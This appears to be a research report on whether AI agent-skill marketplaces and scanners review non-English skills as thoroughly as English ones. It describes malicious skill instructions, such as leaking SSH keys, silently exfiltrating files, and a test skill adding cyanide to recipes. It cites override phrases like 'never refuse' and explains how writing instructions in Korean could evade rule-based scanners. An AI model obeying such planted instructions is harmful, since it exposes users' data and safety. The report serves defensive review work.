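# Safety review of agent skills and tools written in languages other than English

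## What agent skills are and which languages they are written in

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands, browse the web or send messages on a user's behalf. An agent skill is a folder of instructions that prepares an agent for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or drafting posts for a social network. The instructions are mostly in a file called SKILL.md, written in ordinary prose, and anybody can write one. Authors share their skills through marketplaces, public catalogues that users install from. Some but not all marketplaces check skills for safety, and academic researchers have also run checks. Most skills are in English, but some are in Chinese, French, Korean and other languages. It is an open question whether the checks work as well on those.

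Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the skill format in October 2025 as an open specification that any agent can support. By July 2026, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues had collected 3.8 million SKILL.md files, about 1.88 million of them distinct, from public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub (*GitSkills*, 2026). The marketplace skills.sh listed more than 1.3 million skills on 18 October 2026, according to *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

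### How an agent loads a skill

Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation describes loading in three stages. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one), into its system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. When a user's request matches a description, the agent reads the body of SKILL.md into its context window, which is all the text the model has before it. Other files in the folder stay on disk until the agent needs them. If a skill includes scripts, the agent runs them and sees only their output. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the text of a PDF and a summary. The agent matches the request to a skill called pdf-processing and reads its SKILL.md, but doesn't open a separate guide to filling in forms because the task involves none.

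A skill's description and body can be in any language, but the open Agent Skills specification restricts its name to the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. Even a skill written in Korean therefore has a name in Latin letters.

Prompts and tools raise issues similar to those raised by skills. A prompt is an instruction for a single conversation, whereas a skill stays installed and loads whenever it seems relevant. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a calendar search. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. An MCP server is a program that can offer data, prompt templates and tools. Each tool comes with a description in natural language, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may treat that description as an instruction.

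Plain prose in a skill can cause action because the body of SKILL.md enters the same context window as the user's request, and the model uses both to choose its next command or tool call. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that tells the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys (the files that give access to remote computers) and include them in its reply. That sentence contains no suspicious code, but an agent that obeys it opens the key files and exposes their contents. The same sentence in Korean would have the same effect on a model that reads Korean. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a benign skill can be risky if its author left an unsafe command in it, since the agent may treat anything in the file as an instruction to carry out.

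Most skills have no scripts. Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after filtering. Of these, 27,558 (88.5%) consisted of instructions without bundled scripts. The paper may undercount skills with scripts, because it gives 3,574 both as the number of such skills and as the number of scripts left after the team removed duplicates and boilerplate. Skills that shared a script may therefore be missing from the count. However, Koc and colleagues later found a similar share, with code files in 10% of 67,453 skills from the marketplace ClawHub. A skill without scripts can still contain code, since SKILL.md itself may list commands for the agent to run.

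In the analysis by Liu, Wang and colleagues, skills with scripts had 2.12 times the odds of a vulnerability compared with skills without them. But only about one skill in nine has scripts, so anyone who reviews skills spends most of the time reading prose and needs to be able to read the language it is written in.

### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar danger is malicious code. In December 2025, security researchers at Cato CTRL showed that a skill advertised as a GIF maker could silently download and run the MedusaLocker ransomware. Such code looks much the same whether the text around it is in English or Hindi, so tools that inspect code have a fair chance of working across languages.

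Malicious instructions are natural-language sentences that direct the agent to act against its user. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the example of a documentation skill with a hidden comment that tells the agent to send the user's project files to an outside server and not mention it. An attacker can often use either code or instructions to the same end. Gao and colleagues observe that the same information can be stolen through code that reads and transmits it or through instructions that get the model to disclose it.

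A skill can also harm users when its author means well and the agent follows it correctly, because its content is wrong. *M-SQE* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about rating the quality of skills in several languages, gives some mild examples. One spreadsheet skill gives the wrong setting for a lookup formula, which then fails without warning. In another skill, machine translation into Hindi reversed the logic of an "if" clause, which causes errors in every answer that depends on the clause. A third misstates the customary amount for a Lunar New Year gift. Similar mistakes in a skill about medicines could injure someone.

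Bad advice given in good faith differs from what security researchers call negligence. Liu, Wang and colleagues include negligent developers in their threat model, but by negligence they mean insecure coding or excessive permissions. Their scanner checks for prompt injection (text that gets an agent to follow someone else's instructions instead of its user's), data theft, privilege escalation and supply-chain risk (dependencies or remote code that could bring in something harmful later). A skill that recommended the wrong dose of a drug but accessed no files would fall under none of these categories.

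### What it means to review as thoroughly

Suppose a marketplace holds 100 English skills, 10 of which contain malicious instructions. A reviewer flags 8 of the 10, and also flags 9 of the 90 others. Its sensitivity, the share of problematic items that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of acceptable items that it leaves unflagged, is 81 out of 90, or 90%. Suppose the same reviewer then checks 100 Korean skills with the same mix, and catches only 4 of the 10 malicious ones while raising as many false alarms as before. Its sensitivity falls to 40%, while its specificity stays at 90%. Pooling the two languages, with 93 English skills for every 7 Korean ones, gives a sensitivity of about 77%, which is so close to the English figure that the drop in Korean is easy to miss.

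The review scope is the set of harms that a review looks for. Suppose 5 of the 90 English skills outside the malicious group were written in good faith but recommend dangerous drug doses, and the reviewer, built to find malware and data theft, flagged none of them. It still caught 8 of the 10 harmful skills within its scope, or 80%, but 8 of all 15 harmful skills in the catalogue, or 53%.

Published accuracy figures have both limits. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their scanner on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. It missed 11 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137, for a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of about 94%. But the team had already filtered out non-English skills "for consistency in LLM-assisted analysis", and the labels covered only the four security categories. The test therefore doesn't show how well the scanner would work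 on Korean skills, or on dosage advice in any language.

So the question whether skills in other languages are reviewed as thoroughly as English ones breaks into three:

- **Is the item reviewed at all?** Marketplace checks reach only what passes through a marketplace. Destefanis and colleagues found that developers also reuse skills by copying folders between repositories, with no formal review, and that about half of the files they collected were exact copies of another.
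- **How accurately?** This needs sensitivity and specificity for each language separately, on skills whose true status somebody has established.
- **For which harms?** A review can be equally accurate in every language at finding malware and still have nobody looking for bad medical advice in Hindi.

If the answer to any of these questions differs between languages, there is a coverage gap. A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. For example, a marketplace that scans every upload has no gap on the first question but may have a large one on the second.

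### Which languages skills use

The M-SQE paper gives the most detailed published count by language. In July 2026, Liu, Tao and colleagues audited more than a dozen public collections, with about 84,700 entries in total, and estimated how many entries had body text actually written in each of seven languages.

| Language | Estimated skills | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 79,700 | Total minus everything identified as another language |
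| Chinese | 4,000 | Script test, then expert spot checks |
| French | 700 | Check of every flagged repository |
| Korean | 200 | Script test, then check of every flagged repository |
| Japanese | 80 | Script test, then check of every flagged repository |
| Hindi | 0 | Check of every candidate that the searches turned up |
| Swahili | 0 | Check of every candidate that the searches turned up |

The script test identifies a text's language from its characters. Kana mark it as Japanese, hangul marks it as Korean, and Chinese characters without either mark it as Chinese. The team discarded matches shorter than 25 characters, because an English skill may contain a stray foreign keyword or example, and then checked the remaining repositories for real prose in the language. They counted a skill with a translated title and English instructions as English, which is a sensible way to avoid inflating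 the counts for minority languages.

This method is much weaker for counting English, because the English figure is a remainder. The team looked for only six other languages, so a skill in Spanish, German, Portuguese or Russian would have been counted as English. French and Swahili use the Latin alphabet, so the script test cannot detect them, and their counts depend on keyword searches whose reach is unknown. The two zeros are informative because they mean that a deliberate search found no skills, but some may exist outside these collections or under keywords the team did not try.

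The Chinese estimate is the largest of the positive counts and the least precise. The paper considers it accurate only to an order of magnitude, because a few prolific authors wrote much of the material and spot checks can easily include or miss their work. The published counts put the non-English share of the sample at about 6%, but the share would be 3.5% if the true Chinese count were 2,000 and nearly 11% if it were 8,000. The sample is also narrow, with about 99% of entries coming from two collections on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, and the team did not remove duplicates across sources.

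*From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) provides a rough check on the audit's figure. It ran an automatic language detector over 133,149 skills from skills.sh and found that 9,830, or 7.4%, were not in English. This share is somewhat higher than the audit's, as would be expected if subtraction had hidden languages such as Spanish and German, which a general detector can recognise. But the gap is small enough to have other causes, including the uncertain Chinese figure and the different collections. Together the two studies make it plausible that between 5% and 10% of skills are not in English, at least in the collections that draw on GitHub and skills.sh. If the 7.4% still held for the 1.3 million skills on skills.sh in October 2026, about 96,000 of them would not be in English.

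Hong and colleagues counted the non-English skills in order to discard them. Liu, Wang and colleagues had done the same six months earlier, and *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) converted non-English names and descriptions into English before analysis. Each choice was reasonable for its study, but together they mean that research on skills, including much of the research on their safety, describes English text. Destefanis and colleagues still list which natural languages skills use as an open question for their 1.88 million distinct files.

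### Chinese skills on ClawHub

The mix of languages can look very different on a single marketplace. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, crawled 26,502 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, up to 18 March 2026. After dropping those with missing descriptions or unclear functions, they kept 17,499 English and 3,882 Chinese skills for a comparison of purposes. Chinese skills were thus 18% of those kept, almost four times their share in the M-SQE audit. The two shares are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues compared titles and summaries, whereas the audit required a body in the language. A skill with a Chinese summary and English instructions could count as Chinese in their study and English in the audit. The Chinese share of ClawHub as a whole may also differ from 18%, since the filter removed more than 5,000 skills whose languages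 the paper does not break down, but the 3,882 Chinese skills kept are nearly 15% of everything crawled.

English and Chinese skills also tend to serve different purposes. Hu and colleagues sorted each language's skills into ten clusters by the words in their titles and summaries. The English clusters overlapped considerably and centred on technical building blocks, such as connections to other software, code generation, browser automation and data processing. The Chinese clusters were more distinct and closer to a finished use, such as producing video and other media, running social-media accounts or providing financial services. Part of this comparison relies on their reading of scatter plots, and they had to use different methods to split the two languages into words, so the finer contrasts should be treated with some caution. If the broad pattern is right, it affects what a review should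 cover, because a skill that helps an ordinary user with money can do harm through its content alone, and a malware check would pass it.

The same study found that the platform's own checks had labelled more than 30% of the crawled skills suspicious or malicious. Only about 600 of the roughly 9,000 suspicious skills had a label that named the specific risk, and a persistently large number of skills had no verdict. Hu and colleagues break the risk labels down by domain and function but not by language, so their results cannot show whether ClawHub flagged Chinese skills more or less often than English ones.

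The authors have released their data, so that comparison is possible, but it would be easy to misread. Media and design skills had a high share of risk labels, and media production is especially common among Chinese skills on ClawHub. Chinese skills might therefore be flagged more often because of what they do, even if the reviewer handled both languages equally well. A lower rate could mean that the skills are safer or that the reviewer misses more risks. To separate these explanations, a study would need skills already known to be safe or unsafe that serve the same purpose in both languages, or the same skill in translation.

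## How marketplaces review a skill

ClawHub is the easiest marketplace to examine because OpenClaw, the project that runs it, has published its rules, part of its scanning software and tens of thousands of verdicts. Software does most of the reviewing. Several scanners check each submission and a language model assesses the results, while people seem to review skills mainly after a complaint or a serious finding. The published rules don't require skills to be in English or guarantee a reviewer who reads other languages, so how well ClawHub reviews a Korean skill depends largely on how well its software handles Korean.

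### From virus scans to a model reviewer

ClawHub began screening skills automatically in February 2026, after a malware campaign called ClawHavoc. The security company Koi had audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign, according to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*. Koc and colleagues report that Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew. Some of these skills tricked users into running an installer, and some carried programs that steal passwords.

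OpenClaw responded by partnering with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. ClawHub packed each skill into a ZIP archive and computed its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the archive changes. If VirusTotal already had a result for that hash, ClawHub used it. Otherwise it uploaded the archive for a new scan. The scan included Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to read the whole skill, starting from SKILL.md (VirusTotal, 2026). ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight found benign, attached a warning to those that looked suspicious and blocked downloads of those that looked malicious. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

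The fingerprint and the antivirus engines work the same way in every language, but they do little against a skill that contains only prose. OpenClaw acknowledged in its announcement that a malicious instruction in natural language won't trigger a virus signature. Translating a known malicious skill into Korean would change its fingerprint, but so would changing one letter of the English. The February process therefore relied on Gemini alone to catch a malicious sentence in Korean.

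ClawHub soon added its own model reviewer, ClawScan. ClawHub's *Project Summary* (2026) shows that ClawScan was running by 15 February, when it used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to clear a skill that summarises software projects. In May, OpenClaw still described ClawScan and VirusTotal as the two parts of its audit. Around 1 June, OpenClaw announced that it had added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that combines fixed rules with a language model. ClawScan now received the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own rule-based scanner, and gave the final verdict before a skill went public.

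Dated copies of the documentation show later changes, but not the exact day each was made. On 9 July, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan's risk analysis, and described VirusTotal as supporting evidence that did not replace ClawHub's own judgement. By 21 September, OpenClaw had added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. By 25 November, it had dropped VirusTotal, whose verdict once approved or blocked a skill, from the list of checks. Within ten months, models that read the skill's text were doing most of the reviewing, so the reviewer's command of languages matters more than it did in February.

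### The path of a submission in November 2026

Suppose a developer in Seoul submits a skill whose instructions are in Korean.

1. ClawHub checks the developer's account, the version number and the files, and then holds the release as pending. OpenClaw keeps pending releases out of search and installation until the security checks pass.
2. SkillSpector, A.I.G and a set of fixed rules examine that exact version.
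3. ClawScan passes the files and the scanners' findings to a language model for a verdict. In July this was GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting, according to OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), which lets outsiders run the same review on their own computers. The model can also look through the skill itself.
4. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. Otherwise it goes public with an audit status.
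5. Signed-in users can report the skill, and ClawHub can hide it while it looks into a serious problem.
6. When the developer uploads a new version, ClawHub treats it as a new release and checks it again.

The main statuses are Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* gives the example of a skill that publishes content. The skill may get "Review" with medium risk because it can act through the user's account, even if it works exactly as described.

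ClawScan mainly tests coherence, or whether the skill's name, summary, requested permissions and contents fit together. A skill that asks for a password passes more easily if its stated purpose requires one. With the Korean skill, the model may have to compare an English summary with a Korean body. An attacker could put a harmless description in the summary and the real instructions in the body, where a reviewer that understood only English would miss them.

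There is some evidence that the model can read other languages. In its published verdict on *AIG Scanner*, a Tencent skill on ClawHub, it quotes a Chinese line about a scan that keeps running in the background, and explains in English that a scan aimed at the wrong target may continue after the user's program has stopped waiting for it. The model evidently understood the line and drew a sensible conclusion. But one example isn't enough to estimate what share of problems it would catch in other languages, and someone who reads only Chinese would need to translate the warning.

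Two details could create a coverage gap even if the model understood every language equally well. ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings out of the public summary, so if the model reports lower confidence on Korean text, users will see fewer warnings on Korean skills than on equally risky English ones. Reviews also have a time limit, so a language that slowed the checks would keep more releases out of the marketplace. OpenClaw's engineers use a 91-file skill called chinese-official-writing to investigate a review failure, but their test cases also include a timeout on a skill with a single small file. The documentation doesn't attribute either problem to language, and the Chinese skill's size alone could explain its failure.

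### What people read, and what nobody looks for

The ordinary submission process does not require a person to read the skill. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* mentions staff review alongside automatic checks, statistical signs of abuse and user reports, but does not state how many skills staff read or in which languages. Penalties can also be automatic. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a publisher whose activity looks abusive enough can get an automatic warning, then an automatic ban if the next eligible scan after the deadline gives the same result.

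A small staff could hardly have kept up with new skills in the first half of 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 65,175 skills on 22 June, up from 33,399 about three months earlier. Users provided little feedback on them. Of the June listings, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments. Of the skills with readable text, 85.06% contained signs that they would use at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or connecting to the network. Many harmless skills do these things, so that figure measures how much there is to check rather than how much is dangerous.

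If ClawHub wanted people to read some of the skills, it could start with the most popular ones. The top 1% of listings, about 650 skills, accounted for 21.36% of downloads. Starting there would be a sensible use of reviewers' limited time, but it would probably leave out most skills in smaller languages because they have fewer potential users.

The review covers less than the word "safety" may suggest. ClawScan works from a list of risks to agents published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues guidance on software security. The list includes prompt injection, exposed passwords and unsafe execution. ClawHub's content rules also ban fraud, covert surveillance, impersonation and explicit sexual material, among other things. None of the eight banned categories covers incorrect health advice offered in good faith.

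Koc and colleagues give the example of whoop-central, a skill that handles a user's health data. ClawHub gave it a clean verdict, while SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score because it has access to biometric measurements and login tokens. Both results make sense as judgements about data and access, but neither would show whether medical advice in a skill was correct.

### How often the scanners agree

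Nearly every listed skill gets an automatic review. In March, Hu and colleagues found many skills without a verdict. But in June, Xiong and Zhang found a usable result from ClawHub's model reviewer for 99.42% of listings. Static analysis (the rule-based scanner) covered 97.80%, and VirusTotal covered 97.19%.

A listed Chinese skill was very unlikely to miss the model's review altogether. About 380 listings had no result from the model reviewer. If Chinese skills made up about 15% of ClawHub in June, the minimum share in Hu and colleagues' crawl, there were roughly 9,800 of them. Even if all 380 unreviewed listings had been Chinese, the model would have reviewed 96% of Chinese skills. The same argument doesn't work for Korean, because the site may have fewer than 380 Korean skills. The calculation also leaves out any skills that failed the checks and were never listed.

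Agreement between the scanners was much poorer. All three gave a clear result on 61,990 skills, and their results differed on 23,702 of those, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. The model reviewer alone flagged 15,874.

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, found a similar pattern when they compared SkillSpector, static analysis and VirusTotal on 67,453 skills from 31 May. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.8% and static analysis 6.6%. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, and 81.9% of all flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

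The disagreement is less alarming given that the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector, roughly speaking, detects worrying instructions. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan finally judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan judged suspicious, usually because of unclear disclosure or excessive permissions, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%.

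The division of labour between scanners is a weakness for non-English skills. For 56% of the suspicious skills, SkillSpector was the only scanner that raised a flag. If it handles Chinese less well than English, the other scanners will rarely catch what it misses. ClawScan may catch some of those skills, since it judged 5,333 skills suspicious that no scanner had flagged, but it also relies on a language model and could easily have trouble with the same languages.

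Koc and colleagues call their collection "English-heavy" but give no results by language. They released the text of the skills with the verdicts, so anyone could compare flag rates by language, but as with Hu and colleagues' data, those rates would not reveal the errors. GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the final verdicts, and the release contains no human labels to check them against. Koc and colleagues suggest that a later version could include human labels, with extra examples of skills on which the scanners disagree, but they don't mention choosing examples by language.

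### How often the scanners are right

Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgement. Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, independently labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review, for example about privacy or money, but not merely because it had a sensitive capability. After discussion, they flagged 69 of the 180 skills.

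| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and precision is the share of a scanner's flags that the annotators agreed with. The model reviewer found about three in five of the problematic skills, far more than the other two scanners, but the annotators disagreed with about a third of its flags. Combining the scanners still let problematic skills through, as the annotators would have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three had passed.

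These numbers represent only 276 of the 61,990 skills with three clear results. To make sure that the annotators and the scanners had judged the same files, Xiong and Zhang kept only skills whose latest version matched an archive from 20 March in every file. They drew the 180 from those 276, with 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had, then weighted the results to represent the whole pool.

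This avoided comparing labels and verdicts from different versions, but it produced an unusual pool of skills. None was newer than 20 March or had changed since, while more than half of the listings in June were newer than that date. Authors who update their skills often may also write them differently. The intervals in the table account for sampling 180 skills from the pool, but not for differences between the pool and the rest of ClawHub.

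Xiong and Zhang don't break down their results by language, and they would have learned little from doing so with so few cases. If 15% of the sample had been Chinese, it would have included 27 Chinese skills, of which about 10 would have deserved a flag. If the model reviewer had caught 6 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity on Chinese skills would have run from about 26% to 88%, a range that includes both severe failure and better performance than on English.

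### Weak review in English

Parity with English may be too low a standard. If the best of the three scanners misses two in five problematic skills in a sample that was probably mostly English, a Korean skill could be treated equally and still get a poor review. Between February and May 2026, after the new checks had begun, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also identified five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted the skills after the team reported them.

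The objection seems valid but limited. A marketplace that missed every malicious skill in every language would have no coverage gap, but its review would be useless, so any comparison between languages needs to report the sensitivity for each language as well as the difference. Treating ClawHub's English review as the standard for other languages would also be a mistake.

The language of a skill still matters, even though review already performs poorly in English. The model reviewer finds the most problems, and it also depends most on understanding the text. Its detection rate could therefore fall much further in Korean than that of static analysis, which already misses nearly four in five problematic skills.

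Improving the model could also widen the gap between English and other languages. If ClawHub's engineers raised its sensitivity from 61% to 90% by testing it on English examples, but its performance in Korean did not change, everybody would be at least as well protected as before, but attackers would have a new reason to write in Korean. Including other languages in the tests from the start would be better than discovering the gap through an attack.

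### Reviewers who work in Chinese

Researchers outside the English-speaking world also review skills. In April 2026, Tencent's security researchers audited the 50,000 skills then on ClawHub. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that there were still many warning signs despite the new checks and the clean-up after ClawHavoc, and that newer malicious skills were replacing the old ones. Tencent also mentions a March audit of 2,500 skills by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

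Tencent now has a part in ClawHub's own process because its scanner, A.I.G, is one of those that send findings to ClawScan. A.I.G can't block a skill by itself, but it can flag something in the instructions for the model to check. Its developers work for a Chinese company and can presumably read the Chinese skills that it gets wrong, which is an advantage over developers who would have to rely on translation.

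Tencent's involvement is only indirect evidence about accuracy. A Chinese team can build a scanner that works mainly on code or English text, and a scanner can make the same mistake thousands of times in an audit of 50,000 skills. Tencent's involvement is a reason to be somewhat more hopeful about Chinese than about Korean or Hindi. Neither its audit nor its role in ClawHub's process offers much reassurance about those two languages.

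### Other marketplaces

The marketplace skills.sh publishes reports from three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, which don't always agree. On 16 April 2026, Gen and Snyk both assessed edgeone-clawscan, a Tencent skill that checks an OpenClaw installation for security problems. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *edgeone-clawscan* (2026) rated the skill safe and passed it because it openly discloses that it sends the names and versions of installed extensions to Tencent. Snyk's *edgeone-clawscan* (2026) gave a medium-risk warning because the skill relies on replies from Tencent's server to decide what to do next, which could let outside content influence the agent.

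Both companies had noticed the same connection but judged it differently. They disagreed about how much to trust a disclosed data flow, and there is no sign that language caused the disagreement. Socket's *aig-scanner* (2026) likewise gave a warning to a second Tencent skill, which it considered legitimate but risky because the skill can scan private networks and forwards access tokens to a server. That skill is meant for both Chinese and English speakers. Tencent's *A.I.G Scanner* tells the agent to answer in the user's language, or in Chinese if it can't identify the language. But that instruction is in English, so Socket's assessment barely tests whether its scanner reads Chinese.

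According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic opened its marketplace for Claude add-ons, which include skills, to companies on its Team plan in February 2026. In August it started scanning add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on the Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Anthropic tells everyone else to read the code themselves.

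| Marketplace | Who or what reviews | Harms covered | Does a person read the skill? | Languages named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Scanners and a model reviewer | Security risks and banned uses such as fraud | Staff, in some cases | None in its rules |
| skills.sh | Gen, Socket and Snyk | Security risks | No sign of it in the reports | None in the reports |
| Claude add-ons | Anthropic's scan, on Enterprise plans | Malicious code | Customers on other plans, on Anthropic's advice | Not reported |

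Customers who are advised to read a skill's code also need to be able to read its instructions. An English-speaking team that installs a Korean skill will probably need a translation, and a malicious sentence may be harder to spot in translation. The problem will more often affect customers who don't read English. Over 90% of skills seem to be in English, so a small company whose staff read only Korean would struggle to check most of the catalogue.

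Chinese users can also get skills from SkillHub, which KrASIA's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition* describes as part of Tencent's set of tools around OpenClaw. In March 2026, *Tencent's SkillHub Caught Scraping ClawHub Data* (Rocky, 2026) reported on the technology site King of Computer Media that SkillHub had been copying data from ClawHub. If SkillHub's catalogue started with copies from ClawHub, then ClawHub's checks were the first review for many of the skills that Chinese users found on SkillHub. When ClawHub later blocks a skill, a copy on another marketplace stays available until that marketplace notices the change or catches the problem itself.

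## Rule-based scanners and text in other languages

A rule-based scanner searches a skill's files for fixed patterns without running the files. Rules about code work equally well whatever language the author speaks, but rules about prose look for listed words, which are usually English. The rules in SkillSpector, the NVIDIA scanner whose findings ClawHub passes to its model reviewer, may therefore miss a harmful instruction in Chinese. SkillSpector also has an optional language model, which sometimes reports a harmless skill because it is in Chinese.

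### How SkillSpector turns a file into a score

NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector first applies its rules and then, if the user wants, sends the files to a language model. The July 2026 copy of its README lists 68 patterns in 17 categories. Many of the rules are regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe strings of characters. One matches a Python command that sends data to a web address. Other rules analyse the structure of Python code, trace data from where a program reads it to where it sends it, or compare files with signatures of known malware.

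SkillSpector records every match as a finding with a severity and a confidence level. A critical finding adds 50 points to the skill's score, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, with a maximum score of 100. SkillSpector labels a skill "safe" if it scores 20 or less, "caution" from 21 to 50, and "do not install" above 50.

The cloud company GreenNode read the source code of version 2.8.1 and found that the actual calculation also multiplies each finding's points by its confidence. If the same rule matches several times, the second match counts for half, the third for a quarter and any others for nothing. Findings in executable files count 1.3 times as much.

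GreenNode demonstrates this on chef-assistant, a test skill that comes with SkillSpector. Its SKILL.md has 37 lines of ordinary cooking advice, followed by an instruction to add cyanide to every recipe. A script in the same folder collects passwords and other secrets and sends them to an outside server. With the model switched off, SkillSpector reported six findings.

| Finding | File | Calculation | Points |
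|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | SKILL.md | 50 × 0.95 | 47.50 |
| Collecting secrets | Script | 25 × 0.70 × 1.3 | 22.75 |
| Sending data out, first match | Script | 10 × 0.70 × 1.3 | 9.10 |
| Sending data out, second match | Script | 10 × 0.80 × 0.5 × 1.3 | 5.20 |
| Sending data out, third match | Script | 10 × 0.60 × 0.25 × 1.3 | 1.95 |
| No declared permissions | SKILL.md | 10 × 0.70 | 7.00 |

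The total is 93.5, which SkillSpector rounds down to 93, so it recommends against installing the skill. Just over half of the points come from one English sentence. If the harmful-content rule had missed that sentence, the score would have been 46 and the recommendation "caution". The report would still have included a warning about stolen passwords, but not one about poison.

### Code rules and prose rules

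The findings about the script would be the same if its author were Korean. Judging by NVIDIA's descriptions, at least 24 of the 68 patterns concern dangerous code, data flows, known malware or software dependencies, which have little to do with human language.

Rules about prose are more fragile. Three of them look for attempts to switch off a model's safeguards, and NVIDIA illustrates them with English phrases such as "never refuse" and "no disclaimers". A regular expression for an English phrase can't match a Korean sentence with the same meaning, because it compares only characters.

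Some rules partly work in other languages, since file paths, web addresses and commands usually stay in Latin letters even in a Chinese text. ClawHub's *Skill Finder Cn*, the audit page of a Chinese skill that helps users find other skills, includes a medium-severity finding because the skill appears to read other installed skills. The quoted passage is in Chinese, but it contains a command that lists the SKILL.md file of a newly installed skill, and a scanner can match that file path without understanding the words around it. According to the surrounding text, the command is for checking that the installation worked. The scanner may well have raised the same false alarm in English, but this case shows how a rule can find a suspicious string in a Chinese skill and still miss the explanation.

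The gap therefore mainly affects skills made of instructions, which make up nearly nine in ten skills. It is probably widest for dangerous advice in everyday words, which may contain no path or command for a scanner to match.

Detectors already seem to have more trouble with skills that contain only prose. *SKILLLITE* (2026) compared eight detectors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and precision. On one of its datasets, all eight scored lower on skills without detected code than on skills with several programming languages. SkillSpector, apparently in its rule-only mode, scored 0.31 on the first group and 0.68 on the second. F1 also depends on how many skills in each group are malicious, so the lack of code may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that rules have less to match when a skill is only prose, even before a change of language makes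 them less useful.

### NVIDIA's stated limitation

The May 2026 copy of the NVIDIA README lists non-English content among the scanner's limitations, with the explanation "May miss patterns in other languages". The July copy has the same wording, although NVIDIA had added four patterns since May, three of which are the rules with English examples described above.

Later documents give no sign that NVIDIA has removed the limitation. *SkillSpector v2.9.4* (2026), NVIDIA's release notes of 12 August, announces better detection of hidden instructions and compiled Python files but no support for other languages. NVIDIA's user guide *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, which was online in November, still gives the total as 68 patterns in 17 categories. It doesn't mention the limitation, so a user who reads only the guide could easily assume the rules work in any language.

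NVIDIA says the rules catch most issues but gives no detection rate for English or any other language, so "may miss" could mean one sentence in a hundred or nearly all of them. Xiong and Zhang did not test SkillSpector, but the scanners they tested on ClawHub caught 22% to 61% of problematic skills. The English rate for NVIDIA's rules may therefore not be close to 100%.

Suppose a skill without scripts contains two harmful instructions, one to ignore safety rules and one to send the user's conversation to a stranger. If the skill is in English, each instruction matches a different high-severity rule. By the README's formula, the skill gets 25 + 25 = 50 points, the highest score still rated "caution". If the skill is in Korean and neither rule matches, it gets 0 points and SkillSpector rates it "safe".

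Under the formula in version 2.8.1, these two findings could add at most 50 points. If each had 90% confidence, the English skill would get 45 points, which is still "caution". Missing only one of them could change the recommendation, because a single high-severity finding with 80% confidence adds 20 points, and a skill with 20 points is "safe".

How much this matters depends on how people use the result. An automated check that looks only at SkillSpector's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, would accept both versions, because the code signals a problem only for scores above 50. But NVIDIA's guide advises developers to block a release with any high-severity finding until they fix it or formally accept the risk. A team that followed this advice would block the English version and release the Korean one.

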